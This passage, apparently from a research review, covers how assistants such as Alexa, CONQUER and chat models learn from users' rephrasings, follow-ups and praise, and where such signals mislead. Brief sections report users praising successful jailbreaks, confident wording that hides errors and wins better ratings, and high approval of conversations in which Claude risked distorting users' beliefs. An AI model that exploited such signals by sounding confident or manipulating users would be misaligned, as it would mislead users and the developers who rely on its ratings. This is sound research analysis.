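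The 30% refers only to requests for which the system had a replacement. In the later overview, all of Alexa's replacement methods together changed only about 5% of requests. A longer version of the original paper, published under the same title by Ponnusamy, Roshan Ghias and colleagues (2021), describes a filter that contributed to the system's success. Every four hours, it re-evaluated the replacements and removed those that did worse than leaving the request unchanged.

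A more serious concern is that a model classified which interactions were defects, using the customer's words and Alexa's response. This was much the same evidence that the system learned from. Liu and colleagues at Amazon compared such a model with human annotators on 20,000 randomly chosen requests. The model estimated that replacements reduced defects by 19.8%, and the annotators put the reduction at 17.1%. The model thus slightly overestimated the improvement, but the annotators also found one. Their figure is not exact either, because they had to guess what some customers intended.

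Amazon also used rephrasings to retrain the component that interprets requests. Park, Li and colleagues (2020), in *A Scalable Framework for Learning From Implicit User Feedback*, assumed that when a rephrased request succeeded, its interpretation was also the right one for the earlier, failed request. A rephrasing therefore provided a corrected training example as well as a sign of failure. In a comparison of 2,000 requests, the retrained component interpreted 367 better than before and 196 worse, with no difference for most of the rest. The gains were concentrated in a few kinds of request, such as general knowledge questions, where it interpreted 77 better and 25 worse.

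The ratio of wins to losses here is about 1.9, far below the 11.8 for direct replacements, but the two were measured differently. Park and colleagues counted individual requests, while the 11.8 includes only replacements with a statistically clear effect.

### When the system changes its own evidence

Once replacements are live, customers react to them, but the log attributes those reactions to the original requests. Ponnusamy, Mathialagan and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Aware Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI*, describe how this destabilized the earlier system. For example, customers might ask for the song "Team" and speech recognition might produce "play theme". Enough of them rephrase that the system learns to substitute "play team by lorde". Customers now get the right song and stop rephrasing, so "play theme" looks like a successful request in the new logs.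 The model retrained on those logs drops the substitution, customers start rephrasing again, and the cycle repeats.

Recording the replacement as an extra step between the original request and whatever the customer says next is an obvious remedy, but it causes trouble when the replacement is bad. If the system changes a good request, "play la da dee", to "play lady", customers will complain or rephrase. In the log, "play la da dee" then appears to lead to failure, although the replacement caused it. This strengthens the model's prediction that the original request needs correcting.

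The 2022 system combines the two approaches. For each replacement, it compares customers whose request the system replaced with customers whose identical request it left alone. From this it estimates α, the probability that replacing the request works better. It then gives weights to three links in the chain:

- from the original request to the replacement: α
- from the replacement to the customer's next request: β = α^ρ
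- from the original request directly to the next request: γ = 1 − αβ

Here ρ ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the next request resembles the replacement in spelling and sound. A high ρ suggests that the customer is still trying to get the same thing, so it lowers β.

Suppose a replacement is probably good (α = 0.9) and the customer next asks for something unrelated (ρ = 0). Then β is 1 and γ is 0.1, and the model gives most of the weight to the path through the replacement. If a replacement is probably bad (α = 0.2) and the customer follows it with a near repetition (ρ = 1), then β is 0.2 and γ is 0.96, and the model treats the next request almost entirely as a reaction to the original one.

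Amazon tested the new system against the old for nearly six weeks in six languages. The new system reduced defects by between 22.7% (German) and 31.2% (French). In a separate test with repeated retraining, the old model became worse at choosing replacements over time while the new one improved, which supports both the explanation of the old model's problem and the fix.

The new system still needs a group of customers whose requests it does not change in order to estimate α. Liu and colleagues created such a group in their experiments by having Alexa leave unchanged 2% of the requests it would otherwise have replaced.

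Evidence can also go out of date. A replacement that turns "play Fearless" into "play Fearless by Taylor Swift" may suddenly become wrong if another artist has a hit with the same title. Ponnusamy and colleagues acknowledge that their model would need a lot of negative feedback to drop a popular replacement with a long record of success, and many customers could get the wrong song in the meantime. Kiseleva, Crestan and colleagues (2014) observe that in search, too, outside events can suddenly make old results unsatisfying and lead people to reformulate their queries. Someone who searched for "CIKM conference" in 2013 wanted that year's website, but a year later the same page was the wrong result.

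### CONQUER and rephrasing as a penalty

Alexa's replacement system corrected the request and left the rest of the assistant unchanged. In *Reinforcement Learning from Reformulations in Conversational Question Answering over Knowledge Graphs*, Kaiser, Saha Roy and Weikum (2021) instead used rephrasing to train the part of a system that chooses the answer. Their system, CONQUER, answers questions from Wikidata, a public database that stores facts as links between things such as films, actors and dates. It starts from the things mentioned in the conversation and follows links to possible answers.

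In one of the paper's examples, the user asks a question about the film *Avengers: Endgame* and then asks, "What was the next from Marvel?" If CONQUER answers "Stan Lee", the user can tell the answer is wrong, because Stan Lee is not a film, and may rephrase the question as "What came next in the series?" The observed signal *s* for that answer is then −1. Any new question counts as approval of the last answer, so *s* is +1 if CONQUER names the right film and the user then asks when it came out.

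CONQUER's policy is a small neural network that assigns a probability π(*a* | *x*) to each link *a*, given the question and its context *x*. During training, the system tries links at random according to these probabilities and records the signal that follows. It then adjusts the network's parameters θ using a method called REINFORCE. In outline, the update is

θ ← θ + η × *s*\* × ∇ log π(*a* | *x*),

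where η sets the size of the step and ∇ log π(*a* | *x*) is the direction that makes the chosen link more probable. The factor *s*\* is the signal minus the average signal in the current batch, divided by the standard deviation. A positive *s*\* makes the link more likely in similar situations, and a negative one makes it less likely. The full update also includes a term that encourages the system to keep trying different links.

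Subtracting the average matters when most answers are wrong. Suppose users rephrase after 80% of the answers in a batch. The average signal is −0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.8, so *s*\* is +2 for a success and −0.5 for a failure. Each success therefore has four times the influence of a failure, which keeps the more numerous failures from outweighing the successes.

The system needs a reaction to every link it tries, and it tried 20 for each training question. The researchers could not keep real users available, so they simulated their reactions with rephrasings collected beforehand. To collect these, they hired 30 computer science graduates, who went through prepared conversations with an early version of the system. Whenever an answer was wrong, the software prompted the participant to rephrase the question, up to four times.

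Kaiser and colleagues trained CONQUER in four settings, combining two types of simulated user with two ways of identifying rephrasings. The ideal user kept rephrasing a question until it got a right answer, then moved on. The noisy user moved on after running out of rephrasings, even if no answer had been right. To identify rephrasings, the system used either correct labels or a classifier. The classifier found 95% of the rephrasings, and 81% of the questions it flagged were rephrasings.

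The main measure was precision at rank 1, the share of questions for which CONQUER's top answer was correct. A question counted as answered if CONQUER got it right within five attempts, so the table also shows the share it got right on the first. The baseline, CONVEX, was an earlier system that could not learn from rephrasings.

| Simulated user | How rephrasings were identified | Precision at rank 1 | Right at first attempt |
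|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | Known for certain | 0.339 | 29% |
| Ideal | Classifier | 0.338 | 28% |
| Noisy | Known for certain | 0.353 | 28% |
| Noisy | Classifier | 0.335 | 26% |
| Baseline (CONVEX) | – | 0.225 | 18% |

Precision stayed between 0.335 and 0.353 in all four settings. Kaiser and colleagues concluded that the method is robust to noise and suggested that a little noise may help it cope with new conversations. The first-attempt figures are less favourable, falling by about three points from the cleanest setting to the noisiest, but CONQUER still clearly beats the baseline in every case.

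The noise in these tests was mild. Even the noisy user never abandoned a question after the first wrong answer, and gave up only when no recorded rephrasings were left, after four at most. Real users may give up immediately, which would give many wrong answers a signal of +1. The participants also had no information needs of their own, and the software told them when to rephrase. The experiment shows that a system can learn from rephrasings when they reliably follow mistakes, but it doesn't measure how reliably rephrasings follow mistakes in ordinary use.

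Part of CONQUER's lead over CONVEX comes from its design. When the researchers trained it on correct answers, using the original questions without rephrasings, it still beat CONVEX by 0.263 to 0.184.

### Recognising a rephrasing

The simplest way to detect rephrasing automatically is to compare two consecutive requests. Hassan and colleagues counted the second query as a reformulation if it came within five minutes of the first and the number of words they shared, ignoring small spelling differences, was at least 35% of the length of the longer query. This rule matched human judgments for 77% of pairs, and a trained classifier with more detailed features matched them for 87%.

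Requests that share many words are not always rephrasings. "Weather in new york city" and "hotels in new york city" share four of their five words but express different needs. The classifier handled such pairs better because it treated "new york city" as a single unit. A person who looks up the heights of several celebrities will type "how tall is" repeatedly, and may be satisfied each time. Synonyms can cause the opposite error, where a true rephrasing is missed because it shares hardly any words with the original.

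Timing helps to separate these cases. In a week of search logs, Hassan and colleagues found that people clicked on a query's results less than average when they entered a similar query within five minutes. After a longer gap, similarity was no longer associated with fewer clicks. Someone who found the results for "christmas crafts for kids" useful might come back later to search for "easy snowman christmas crafts".

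The rest of the conversation can also help identify which rephrasing worked. Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Contextual Rephrase Detection for Reducing Friction in Dialogue Systems*, trained a language model to find the successful rephrasing by reading a whole session with Alexa, including Alexa's responses and the time between requests. In one session, a customer asked for "play tyler hero explicit" without success. A method that only compared pairs of sentences picked the most similar later request, "play tyler hero explicit by jack harlow", but the one that worked was "play tyler hero by jack harlow".

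In 5,463 sessions where people had identified a rephrasing, the context model found exactly the right request about 28 percentage points more often than the best method based on sentence pairs. Information about time gaps accounted for only 1.4 points of its performance. The test was hard because the researchers chose sessions in which Alexa's Markov chain had missed the rephrasing. But every session contained a rephrasing, so the test could not measure how often the model would detect one where there was none.

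False alarms can be hard to avoid even with context. In another of the paper's examples, a customer asks how far away Twin Lakes, Iowa, is, and Alexa cannot answer. The customer then asks about Fort Dodge and Storm Lake, two other places in Iowa. These are new questions, although the wording is almost identical and the first answer did fail. Mistaking them for rephrasings may not matter to a developer who only wants to know that the first answer failed, but Alexa's method would learn to answer questions about one town with the distance to another.

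The time limits don't carry over directly to chat assistants. A user hears within moments that Alexa can't find a song, but may spend ten minutes running a chat assistant's code before rephrasing the request.

### Rephrasing that is no verdict on the answer

Even a correctly identified rephrasing may not mean that the answer was bad, because an earlier step may have failed. Liu and colleagues describe a customer who says "play it will rain" so quickly that the speech recognizer produces "play evil rain". Alexa replies that it can't find the song "evil rain", which is a correct answer to the text it received. If the customer then repeats the request with more emphasis, training the answering component to avoid that reply would penalize the wrong part of the system. Liu and colleagues instead treat the similar sound of the two requests as evidence of a speech recognition error. In a written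 chat, a typing error can cause the same problem.

In other cases the first request was too vague for any single answer to satisfy everyone who made it. People who searched for "chiropractor" often followed it with "chiropractor salary", "what is a chiropractor" or the name of a city. How to count such a rephrasing depends on what the developer wants to improve. It is weak evidence about whether the answer was a sensible response to the request as worded, but it does show that the user didn't get what they wanted. A better assistant might have asked a question or used what it knew about the user.

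People also change their minds. Alexa's original system learned to turn "play carter five by lil wayne" into "play carter four by lil wayne", which is a different album. Ponnusamy and colleagues suggest that in such cases the first request had often failed for a while, so customers settled for something similar. The second request followed a real failure but was not a better wording of the first. They found this kind of error hard to detect automatically, because changing the title is often the right correction.

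A user who repeats a writing request may want a second version. Someone who asked for a wedding toast and got a good one may still write "give me a toast for my sister's wedding" to collect options. A program that compares sentences would classify this message as a rephrasing because it is almost identical to the first request. CONQUER's rule would then give the first toast −1, the same reward as an answer that named the wrong person. Such cases should be rarer for factual questions, because a user who has the right answer has little reason to ask again.

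These errors also matter more as assistants improve, because when most answers are good, needless rephrasings can make up a large share of all rephrasings even if they are rare.

### Users who give up without rephrasing

The opposite error occurs when a user gets a bad answer and doesn't try again. In the search experiment, the classifier that looked only at the next query missed 32% of the dissatisfied searchers. Hassan and colleagues explain that some people give up without reformulating. Every query in that experiment was followed by another, so the people who gave up had moved on to search for something else. In the full logs, a third of queries were not followed by another, so the method cannot be used on them.

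Alexa's system could detect some failures after which the customer left without rephrasing, because Alexa often reports its own failures. A session counts as a failure if Alexa says it can't find an artist and the customer leaves, but as a success if Alexa plays the wrong song and the customer walks out without a word. Such missed failures are more common with an assistant that writes fluent answers to every question, since a wrong answer may give no sign that anything went wrong.

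Users also have to notice a mistake before they can rephrase. Kaiser and colleagues point out that people who ask a question don't know the correct answer, though they can often reject an answer of the wrong type. A user who asks for the next Marvel film and gets "Stan Lee" will probably try again, but if the answer is the title of the wrong Marvel film, the user may believe it and ask when it came out. CONQUER would then record the wrong answer as a success. The noise is response-dependent because the chance of a rephrasing depends on how plausible the mistake looks.

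## Follow-up questions and other replies

CONQUER's rule counts any new question in favour of the previous answer. But people ask follow-up questions, which build on an answer they have just read, for different reasons. Some are curious. In an example from Kaiser and colleagues, the user learns when a Spider-Man film came out and then asks, "So who was Spidey?" Others are trying to complete a task. *Using LLMs to Investigate Correlations of Conversational Follow-up Queries with User Satisfaction* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2024) describes a person shopping for a dishwasher who asked a search assistant to compare its earlier results in a table.

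A follow-up question can also be a sign that the answer fell short. Liu and colleagues at New York University give the example "Could you label y-axis in this plot?", which suggests that the answer lacked something the user expected. "Are you sure?" expresses doubt. Some next messages are hardly reactions at all, because they answer a question from the assistant. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that asks whether the user wants a story or a plan for writing one. If the user replies "a story", the developer learns little about how good the assistant's message was.

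The polarity of a reaction is whether it counts for or against the answer. A follow-up question can have either polarity, and its wording often doesn't show which. "Can you make it longer?" may come from someone who is enjoying a story, or from someone who asked for ten pages and got two.

### Two ways to sort replies

*Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* sorts messages that refer to the assistant's last answer into one positive and four negative types. One of the researchers read 300 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M and discarded those that were offensive or not in English. The remaining 223 contained 101 cases of feedback.

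| Type of reply | Example | Polarity | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating or rephrasing the request | "Actually, I wanted..." | Negative | 37 |
| Pointing out an error, with a correction | "No, I wanted..." | Negative | 18 |
| Pointing out an error, without a correction | "That's incorrect" | Negative | 13 |
| Asking for clarification | "Was it like that?" | Negative | 24 |
| Praise | "Thank you!" | Positive | 9 |

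The researchers' explanation for the shortage of praise is that users may get a better answer by correcting the assistant but gain nothing by thanking it.

The researchers place requests for clarification "somewhat in the middle", because a user who asks for more detail usually thinks the answer is on the right track. They still count these requests as negative feedback, and they expect them to become more common as models improve. If they are right, a developer using this scheme could see negative feedback rise because answers have improved.

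It can also be hard to tell a request for clarification from a new request. One user said they wanted to know how the assistant worked, and it replied with a general description and an invitation to ask more. The user then asked, "Can I make you on my own computer?" A language model used to detect feedback classified this as a request for clarification. The human annotator considered it a new request and therefore not feedback.

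Shaikh and colleagues classify messages by their role in grounding, the process by which people in a conversation make sure they understand each other. Some messages address a misunderstanding, such as rephrasing or a correction ("I meant do it in JavaScript, not Python"). Others are meant to resolve an uncertainty, such as a clarification ("What did you mean by that?"). A third group advances the conversation and includes follow-ups and "next turns", the moves one would expect at that point, such as answering a question.

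In this scheme, a follow-up implies that the user understood the answer, but not necessarily that the answer was good. Liu and colleagues compared the two schemes and found that five of the seven kinds of user reply corresponded to a feedback type. They do not consider the other two, follow-ups and next turns, to be feedback.

Keeping these messages separate is sensible, but they can be hard to tell apart. Three of Shaikh's team labelled ten dialogues from each of three collections, and much of their early disagreement was about whether a message was a clarification or a follow-up. The examples in the two papers show why. In both, the user asks for a change to something the assistant has just produced, but Shaikh and colleagues class "Can you make it longer?" as a follow-up, while Liu and colleagues treat the request to label the y-axis as negative feedback.

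### The polarity of a further question

Other developers classify follow-up questions differently. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on users' reactions in WildChat and counted relevant follow-up questions as "positive engagement". Nam and colleagues, in their work on Google's coding assistant, classified questions by tone. They treated "Why did you use a deprecated library?" as dissatisfaction, but made no judgement when the user asked about something unrelated.

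| Scheme | Kind of further question | Polarity |
|---|---|---|
| Kaiser and colleagues | Any new question | Positive |
| Peng and colleagues | Relevant follow-up question | Positive |
| Shaikh and colleagues | Follow-up question | None, though it implies understanding |
| *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* | Request for clarification | Negative |
| Liu and colleagues | Request for something missing | Negative |
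| Nam and colleagues | Complaint phrased as a question | Negative |
| Nam and colleagues | Unrelated question | None |

Two developers could therefore derive opposite labels from the same log. The request to label the y-axis does not restate the original request, so CONQUER's rule would presumably give the unlabelled plot +1, while Liu and colleagues would count the same plot as a failure.

Some of the disagreement comes from differences between the products. CONQUER's short factual answers are unlikely to be incomplete, so a further question probably means that the user has moved on. A plot or code can be partly right, and the user may need several more messages to get the rest.

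### Labelling whole conversations

To see how feedback develops over a conversation, Liu and colleagues labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations, 75 from LMSYS-Chat-1M and 34 from WildChat. Two of them independently labelled about half of the conversations. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.70 on whether a message contained feedback, 0.74 on whether it was positive, negative or neither, and 0.60 on the exact type. People who have studied the same guidelines can thus mostly agree on whether a message is a complaint, and somewhat less on what kind, but their agreement doesn't establish that the user was dissatisfied.

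Negative feedback was common, especially later in the conversations, and praise was rare. In the WildChat sample, 30 of 34 second messages contained feedback, as did 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth onwards. The LMSYS figures were 43 of 74 and 24 of 25. The LMSYS figures don't show how common feedback is in general, because the researchers reused conversations in which the earlier study had already found feedback. They chose the WildChat conversations at random, but there were only 34, and a few long ones could account for many of the later messages.

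Peng and colleagues found much less negative feedback in the same collection. They had a language model, gpt-oss-120b, classify 10,000 next messages from WildChat, and it found negative feedback in 17%, praise in 1% and no explicit feedback in 82%. Differences in definition explain only part of the gap. When the researchers read a sample of the messages without feedback, 14% were relevant follow-up questions and the rest were unrelated new requests. Counting all such follow-up questions as negative would raise the negative share to about 29%, still far below Liu and colleagues' figure.

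Some of Liu and colleagues' own figures are also hard to reconcile. They report separate scores for an automatic labeller on positive, negative and neutral messages, but these match its overall score only if about three quarters of the messages contained no feedback. In both papers, complaints far outnumber praise, but the share of messages that contain feedback remains uncertain.

Complaints may be more common in later turns partly because satisfied users have already left. Complaints also cluster within conversations. Shaikh and colleagues found that 12% of first turns in WildChat conversations addressed a misunderstanding, compared with 30% of turns that came right after one that did. In logs from Microsoft's Bing Chat, the figures were 8% and 32%. Five complaints in one conversation may all stem from one misunderstanding, so they are weaker evidence than five complaints from different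 users.

The user's next message also depends on the original request. Shaikh and colleagues trained a language model to predict what kind of message the user would send next from the request alone. It scored 0.61 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, so the request contained some information about the reaction. For example, the model predicted that "I need to remove a heart" would lead to a correction. That request could refer to surgery, a drawing or a line of code. If one version of an assistant receives more requests like this than another, it will receive more corrections even if its answers are just as good.

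### Automatic labelling

Nobody can label millions of conversations by hand, so developers use a language model. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, examples of each type of feedback. When it labelled full conversations, it chose the correct label for 49% of messages, out of six options (the five types of feedback and "no feedback"). With the instructions from the earlier study, its accuracy was 22%.

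Errors in polarity matter more for training than errors in the exact type. The model's accuracy was 55% when the only choices were positive, negative and neither. The researchers agreed with only 30% of its negative labels and 26% of its positive labels. A developer who trained on these labels would have penalised many answers that nobody had complained about.

Newer models seem to do better at recognising explicit complaints and thanks. Peng and colleagues inspected 200 of gpt-oss-120b's labels and found that most of the messages it marked as positive or negative did express that kind of feedback. They don't report an exact accuracy, and their model had a simpler task, since it chose between three labels and judged one message at a time.

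### What users praise

Praise looks like the safest signal, because a user who writes "great answer" is explicitly giving positive feedback. To test whether praise identifies good answers, Liu and colleagues looked at the requests that came before it. From each of the two collections, they took 1,000 requests whose answers drew praise, 1,000 whose answers drew negative feedback and 1,000 chosen at random.

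An automatic toxicity detector rated the praised group as slightly more toxic than the random group in both collections. Some of these users were praising a successful jailbreak, an attempt to talk a model into breaking its rules. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, many praised the model to encourage it to keep producing harmful material.

The researchers also scored the requests on seven criteria, including how specific they were and whether they concerned a real-world problem. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, requests that led to praise met 18% of the criteria on average, compared with 31% for random requests. In WildChat, they met slightly more than random requests did (33% compared with 31%), mainly because far more of them called for creativity. The two services attracted different users. People came to the site behind LMSYS-Chat-1M to test models against each other, while WildChat offered free access to anyone who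 agreed to share their conversations. The usefulness of praise as a signal therefore depends on who uses the product and why.

Liu and colleagues found little sign that complaints about refusals had distorted the negative feedback in a similar way. Refusals made up less than 3% of the answers in every group and were about as common before praise as before complaints.

These comparisons are rough because the researchers used automatic labels to find praise and complaints. Mislabelled messages would tend to make the groups look more alike, so the true differences may be larger. Though rough, the comparisons give developers good reason not to reward every answer that a user praises.

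### Which follow-ups come after poor answers

Kim and colleagues studied Cue:, a search assistant from the South Korean company Naver that answers in full sentences. They first watched 72 people use it for tasks such as planning a trip with their parents. They used these conversations to list the reasons people sent another query and, separately, what that query did. They then had GPT-4 apply both lists to 2,061 exchanges from real use in early 2024, each made up of a query, an answer and the next query. Trained evaluators had rated how well each answer met the user's need.

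Ratings were lower when the user's next query restated what they had meant, criticised the answer, swapped one condition for another or excluded something, for instance by asking for restaurants again but without seafood. The paper calls restated requests "clarifying queries", but most of them are what other researchers call rephrasings, because users were clarifying their own requests.

Requests for additional information were different, because the evaluators were generally satisfied with the answers that led to them. Kim and colleagues conclude that these users were content but wanted more. This is a reason to doubt the negative label that *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* gives to requests for clarification, since a developer who used that label could penalise good answers.

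The evaluators were not the people who had asked the questions, so they had to guess what each user wanted. In tests on laboratory conversations, GPT-4 correctly identified the reason for a query only 74% of the time and what the query did only 71% of the time. The researchers also dropped 239 exchanges in which the evaluators couldn't tell what the user wanted or judged that the answer had failed completely, so the results don't show how people follow up on the worst answers.

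### What users thought but didn't write

Asking the person who sent a follow-up question is a more direct way to learn what it means. For *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) paid 1,058 people to use an assistant for everyday tasks of their own choosing. Each participant talked to one of 20 models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, without knowing which. Participants could click a button next to each answer to write a note about where and why they were satisfied or dissatisfied. The assistant could not see these notes.

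In these conversations, about 76% of the messages that came after an answer extended the task or built on it, and only 4% tried the same request again. In their notes, participants approved of the answer 72% of the time, were partly satisfied 3% of the time and otherwise found something wrong with its content, presentation or scope. Whatever they had written about the answer, their next message usually extended the task. A follow-up alone is therefore weak evidence of satisfaction or dissatisfaction.

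One participant who was preparing to travel abroad for a conference got a standard checklist from the assistant. They complained in the private note that it was generic and ignored the conference, but their next message only asked for a more structured breakdown, which reads as if they were making progress.

Jin and colleagues counted 1,000 cases of dissatisfaction in the notes but only 450 in the messages. The gap may be smaller in ordinary use, because participants were told to say what dissatisfied them, which may have made them more critical. They were also paid, so some may have carried on where other users would have left. The model that classified their messages was given each one with only the same user's previous message, not the answer in between, so it could have misclassified some requests to fix an answer as ordinary progress.

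Even more capable models can't reliably infer users' reactions from their messages. The researchers gave GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 the conversation, including the next message, and asked them to infer the user's private reaction. Another language model compared each guess with the user's actual note on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 2.54, about halfway between "minimal" and "partial" overlap. The messages often don't contain the information the models need, since several reactions could lead to the same words.

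Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fluent Responses*, found the same difficulty with an easier question, whether the user was dissatisfied at all. They used 824 messages from 107 ChatGPT conversations whose users had marked the answers that disappointed them. About 18% of the messages followed such an answer. The researchers measured how well different methods ranked these messages above the others. Random ranking would score 17.8% and perfect ranking 100%. GPT-5.1 scored 25.9% when given only the next message. The best methods, which the researchers trained or fitted on part of the data, scored about 33%.

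When GPT-5.1 also saw the assistant's answer, its score fell to 19.9%, barely better than random. Saito and colleagues suggest that it mistook ordinary changes of subject for annoyance. In one example, the assistant explained how to program a search function, and the user replied with a line of code, "displaySearchResults(results)". The model took this as dissatisfaction, but the user was content with the answer.

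Some methods detected dissatisfaction better when they could compare a user's message with that user's previous one. One user asked for an Instagram profile text for a watch shop and, after reading the answer, wrote only "SHORTER". It is hard to judge the user's mood from that word alone, but it is abrupt compared with the longer request before it. One method that looks for unusual messages improved from 20.0% to 32.8% with this comparison. The dataset is small, so the exact scores are uncertain, but even the best methods missed most of the dissatisfaction or mixed it up with false alarms.

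Even a correctly identified complaint may apply only to the person who made it. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, extracted negative feedback from several public collections of chats and used Gemini 3 Flash to judge whether each case should change the answer for everyone who asks the same question. Only 47.9% of cases were judged to do so, and a human reviewer agreed with 86% of a sample of these judgments. In one of the remaining cases, a user asked for a pasta recipe and then said that it should be vegan. An assistant that remembers this user could use the correction, but if a developer trained on it for everyone, people who had asked for ordinary pasta might get a vegan recipe.

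## How noisy signals can still rank answers, and when they cannot

Users' reactions may show which of two assistants gives better answers even if a developer can't tell whether a particular user was dissatisfied. Misleading reactions can cancel out in the comparison, but only if they are equally common for both assistants.

Suppose that 20% of an assistant's answers are bad. Users rephrase their request after 40% of the bad answers and 10% of the good ones. In 1,000 conversations with one answer each, the 200 bad answers lead to 80 rephrasings, and the 800 good answers also lead to 80. Bayes' rule expresses the same calculation in probabilities:

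P(bad | rephrasing) = (0.4 × 0.2) / (0.4 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.5.

A rephrasing therefore raises the probability that the answer was bad from 20% to 50%. Of the 840 answers without a rephrasing, 120 are bad, so the absence of a rephrasing lowers the probability to about 14%. A developer who labelled every rephrased answer bad would mislabel half of them. The label also becomes less reliable as the assistant improves. If only 5% of answers were bad, a rephrasing would raise the probability to 17%.

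### Why averages keep the ranking

The flip rate is the probability that the behaviour points the wrong way, given the answer's true quality. Let the signal *s* be 1 if the user doesn't rephrase and 0 if they do. Good answers then have a flip rate *a* of 0.1. Bad answers have a flip rate *b* of 0.6, because users don't rephrase after 60% of them. If *q* is the share of good answers, then

average of *s* = (1 − *a*) × *q* + *b* × (1 − *q*) = *b* + (1 − *a* − *b*) × *q*.

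This is a straight line in *q* with a slope of 1 − *a* − *b*, here 0.3. If two assistants have the same flip rates and the slope is positive, the one with the larger share of good answers gets the higher average. The average itself doesn't measure quality, since an assistant that gave only bad answers would still score 0.6.

The slope, which statisticians call Youden's index, is positive whenever users rephrase more often after bad answers than after good ones. At zero, the signal contains no information about quality. A negative slope reverses the ranking. This could happen if a developer treated continuation as a sign of quality in a spreadsheet assistant. If 50% of users wrote again after a bad formula and 30% after a good one, the slope would be −0.2 and the worst assistant would rank first.

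### The cost in conversations

Assistant A gives 80% good answers and assistant B gives 85%. Users rephrase after 16% of A's answers and 14.5% of B's, so a five-point gap in quality becomes a gap of 1.5 points in the log. The usual estimate of how many conversations a developer needs with each assistant is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 corresponds to a test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the gap. For rates of 0.16 and 0.145, *n* is roughly 9,000. If the developer knew which answers were really bad, the rates would be 0.20 and 0.15, and about 900 conversations would be enough.

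The number of examples needed grows roughly with one over the square of the slope, so halving the slope quadruples it. A product with millions of users can collect that many, but a small company may not be able to, and even a large one may have too few examples of a rare kind of request.

### Training on a noisy signal

In theory, the slope also decides whether training on the signal helps. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed a method in which a model writes several answers to each request and learns to favour those with above-average rewards. If *p* is the share of bad answers, σ the standard deviation of the rewards and η the speed of learning, then *p* changes over time at the rate

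d*p*/d*t* = −η × (slope / σ) × *p*² × (1 − *p*)².

Every factor except the slope is positive, so bad answers disappear if the slope is positive and take over if it is negative. The amount of noise only affects how fast this happens. The researchers tested this by using deliberately corrupted rewards to train a small model to write Python programs. Its accuracy rose when the slope was positive and fell when it was negative.

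Real training stops before reaching the long run that the theory describes, so slower learning can also mean a worse result. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, reports that Rad and colleagues' model scored 20.8 with correct rewards. At a slope of 0.3, as in the example here, it scored 16.0 when most errors were rejections of good programs and 14.6 when most were acceptances of bad ones.

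Models also differ in how much noise they tolerate. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a Qwen model improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test even though researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions. Without noise, it reached 75.9%. A Llama model collapsed when they reversed the rewards for only 30%, although the slope of 0.4 should only have slowed its learning. Users' errors are often not random, unlike the errors in these experiments.

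### When a confident tone hides mistakes

Only 78% of Assistant C's answers are good, but it sounds so confident that users rephrase after just 25% of the bad ones. Its overall rephrasing rate is 0.22 × 25% + 0.78 × 10% = 13.3%.

| Invented assistant | Good answers | Rephrasing after bad answers | Rephrasing after good answers | Overall rephrasing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 40% | 10% | 16.0% |
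| B | 85% | 40% | 10% | 14.5% |
| C | 78% | 25% | 10% | 13.3% |

The worst assistant, C, now looks best. Even if only 60% of its answers were good, it would still appear to tie with A. More data makes the mistake more convincing, because confidence intervals account for chance but not for response-dependent noise, here a flip rate that differs between assistants. With about 13,000 conversations per assistant, the developer would have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant lead for C over B. With 100,000 each, the 95% confidence interval for that lead would run from about 0.9 to 1.5 points.

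An experiment in *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) suggests that tone can have such an effect. Each of 800 people read a model's explanation of a moral judgement and said whether the reasoning contained an error. The researchers had planted errors in many of the explanations and varied how certain the wording sounded. With neutral wording, 47.0% of participants reported an error, compared with 40.5% when the wording was confident. They reported the same trust in the system in both cases. The effect is smaller than the one invented for assistant C, and it comes from people who were asked to look for errors, unlike users of a chat assistant.

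The kind of mistake affected whether participants reported an error more than the tone did. They reported one in 69.0% of explanations that contradicted themselves and 66.3% of those with invented details, but in only 39.4% of those that left out an important step. If users' reactions follow the same pattern, an assistant that leaves out important steps will look better than one that contradicts itself, even if both are wrong equally often.

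Polished work may also receive less scrutiny. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) found that when Claude produced something like a document or an app, users were 5.2 percentage points less likely than in other conversations to point out missing context, 3.7 points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question the reasoning. Anthropic notes that some users may have tested the result outside the chat, which chat logs would not record.

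The flip rate for good answers can vary too. Peng and colleagues found that users often react negatively when a model correctly refuses a sensitive request. To handle unfair complaints in general, *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on rewards for coding assistants, uses a language model to record separately whether the user's reaction was negative and whether it was fair. This helps only if the language model can tell that the answer was right. Approval can also be misplaced. In *Who's in Charge?*, conversations in which Claude risked distorting a user's beliefs, values or actions received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than conversations overall.

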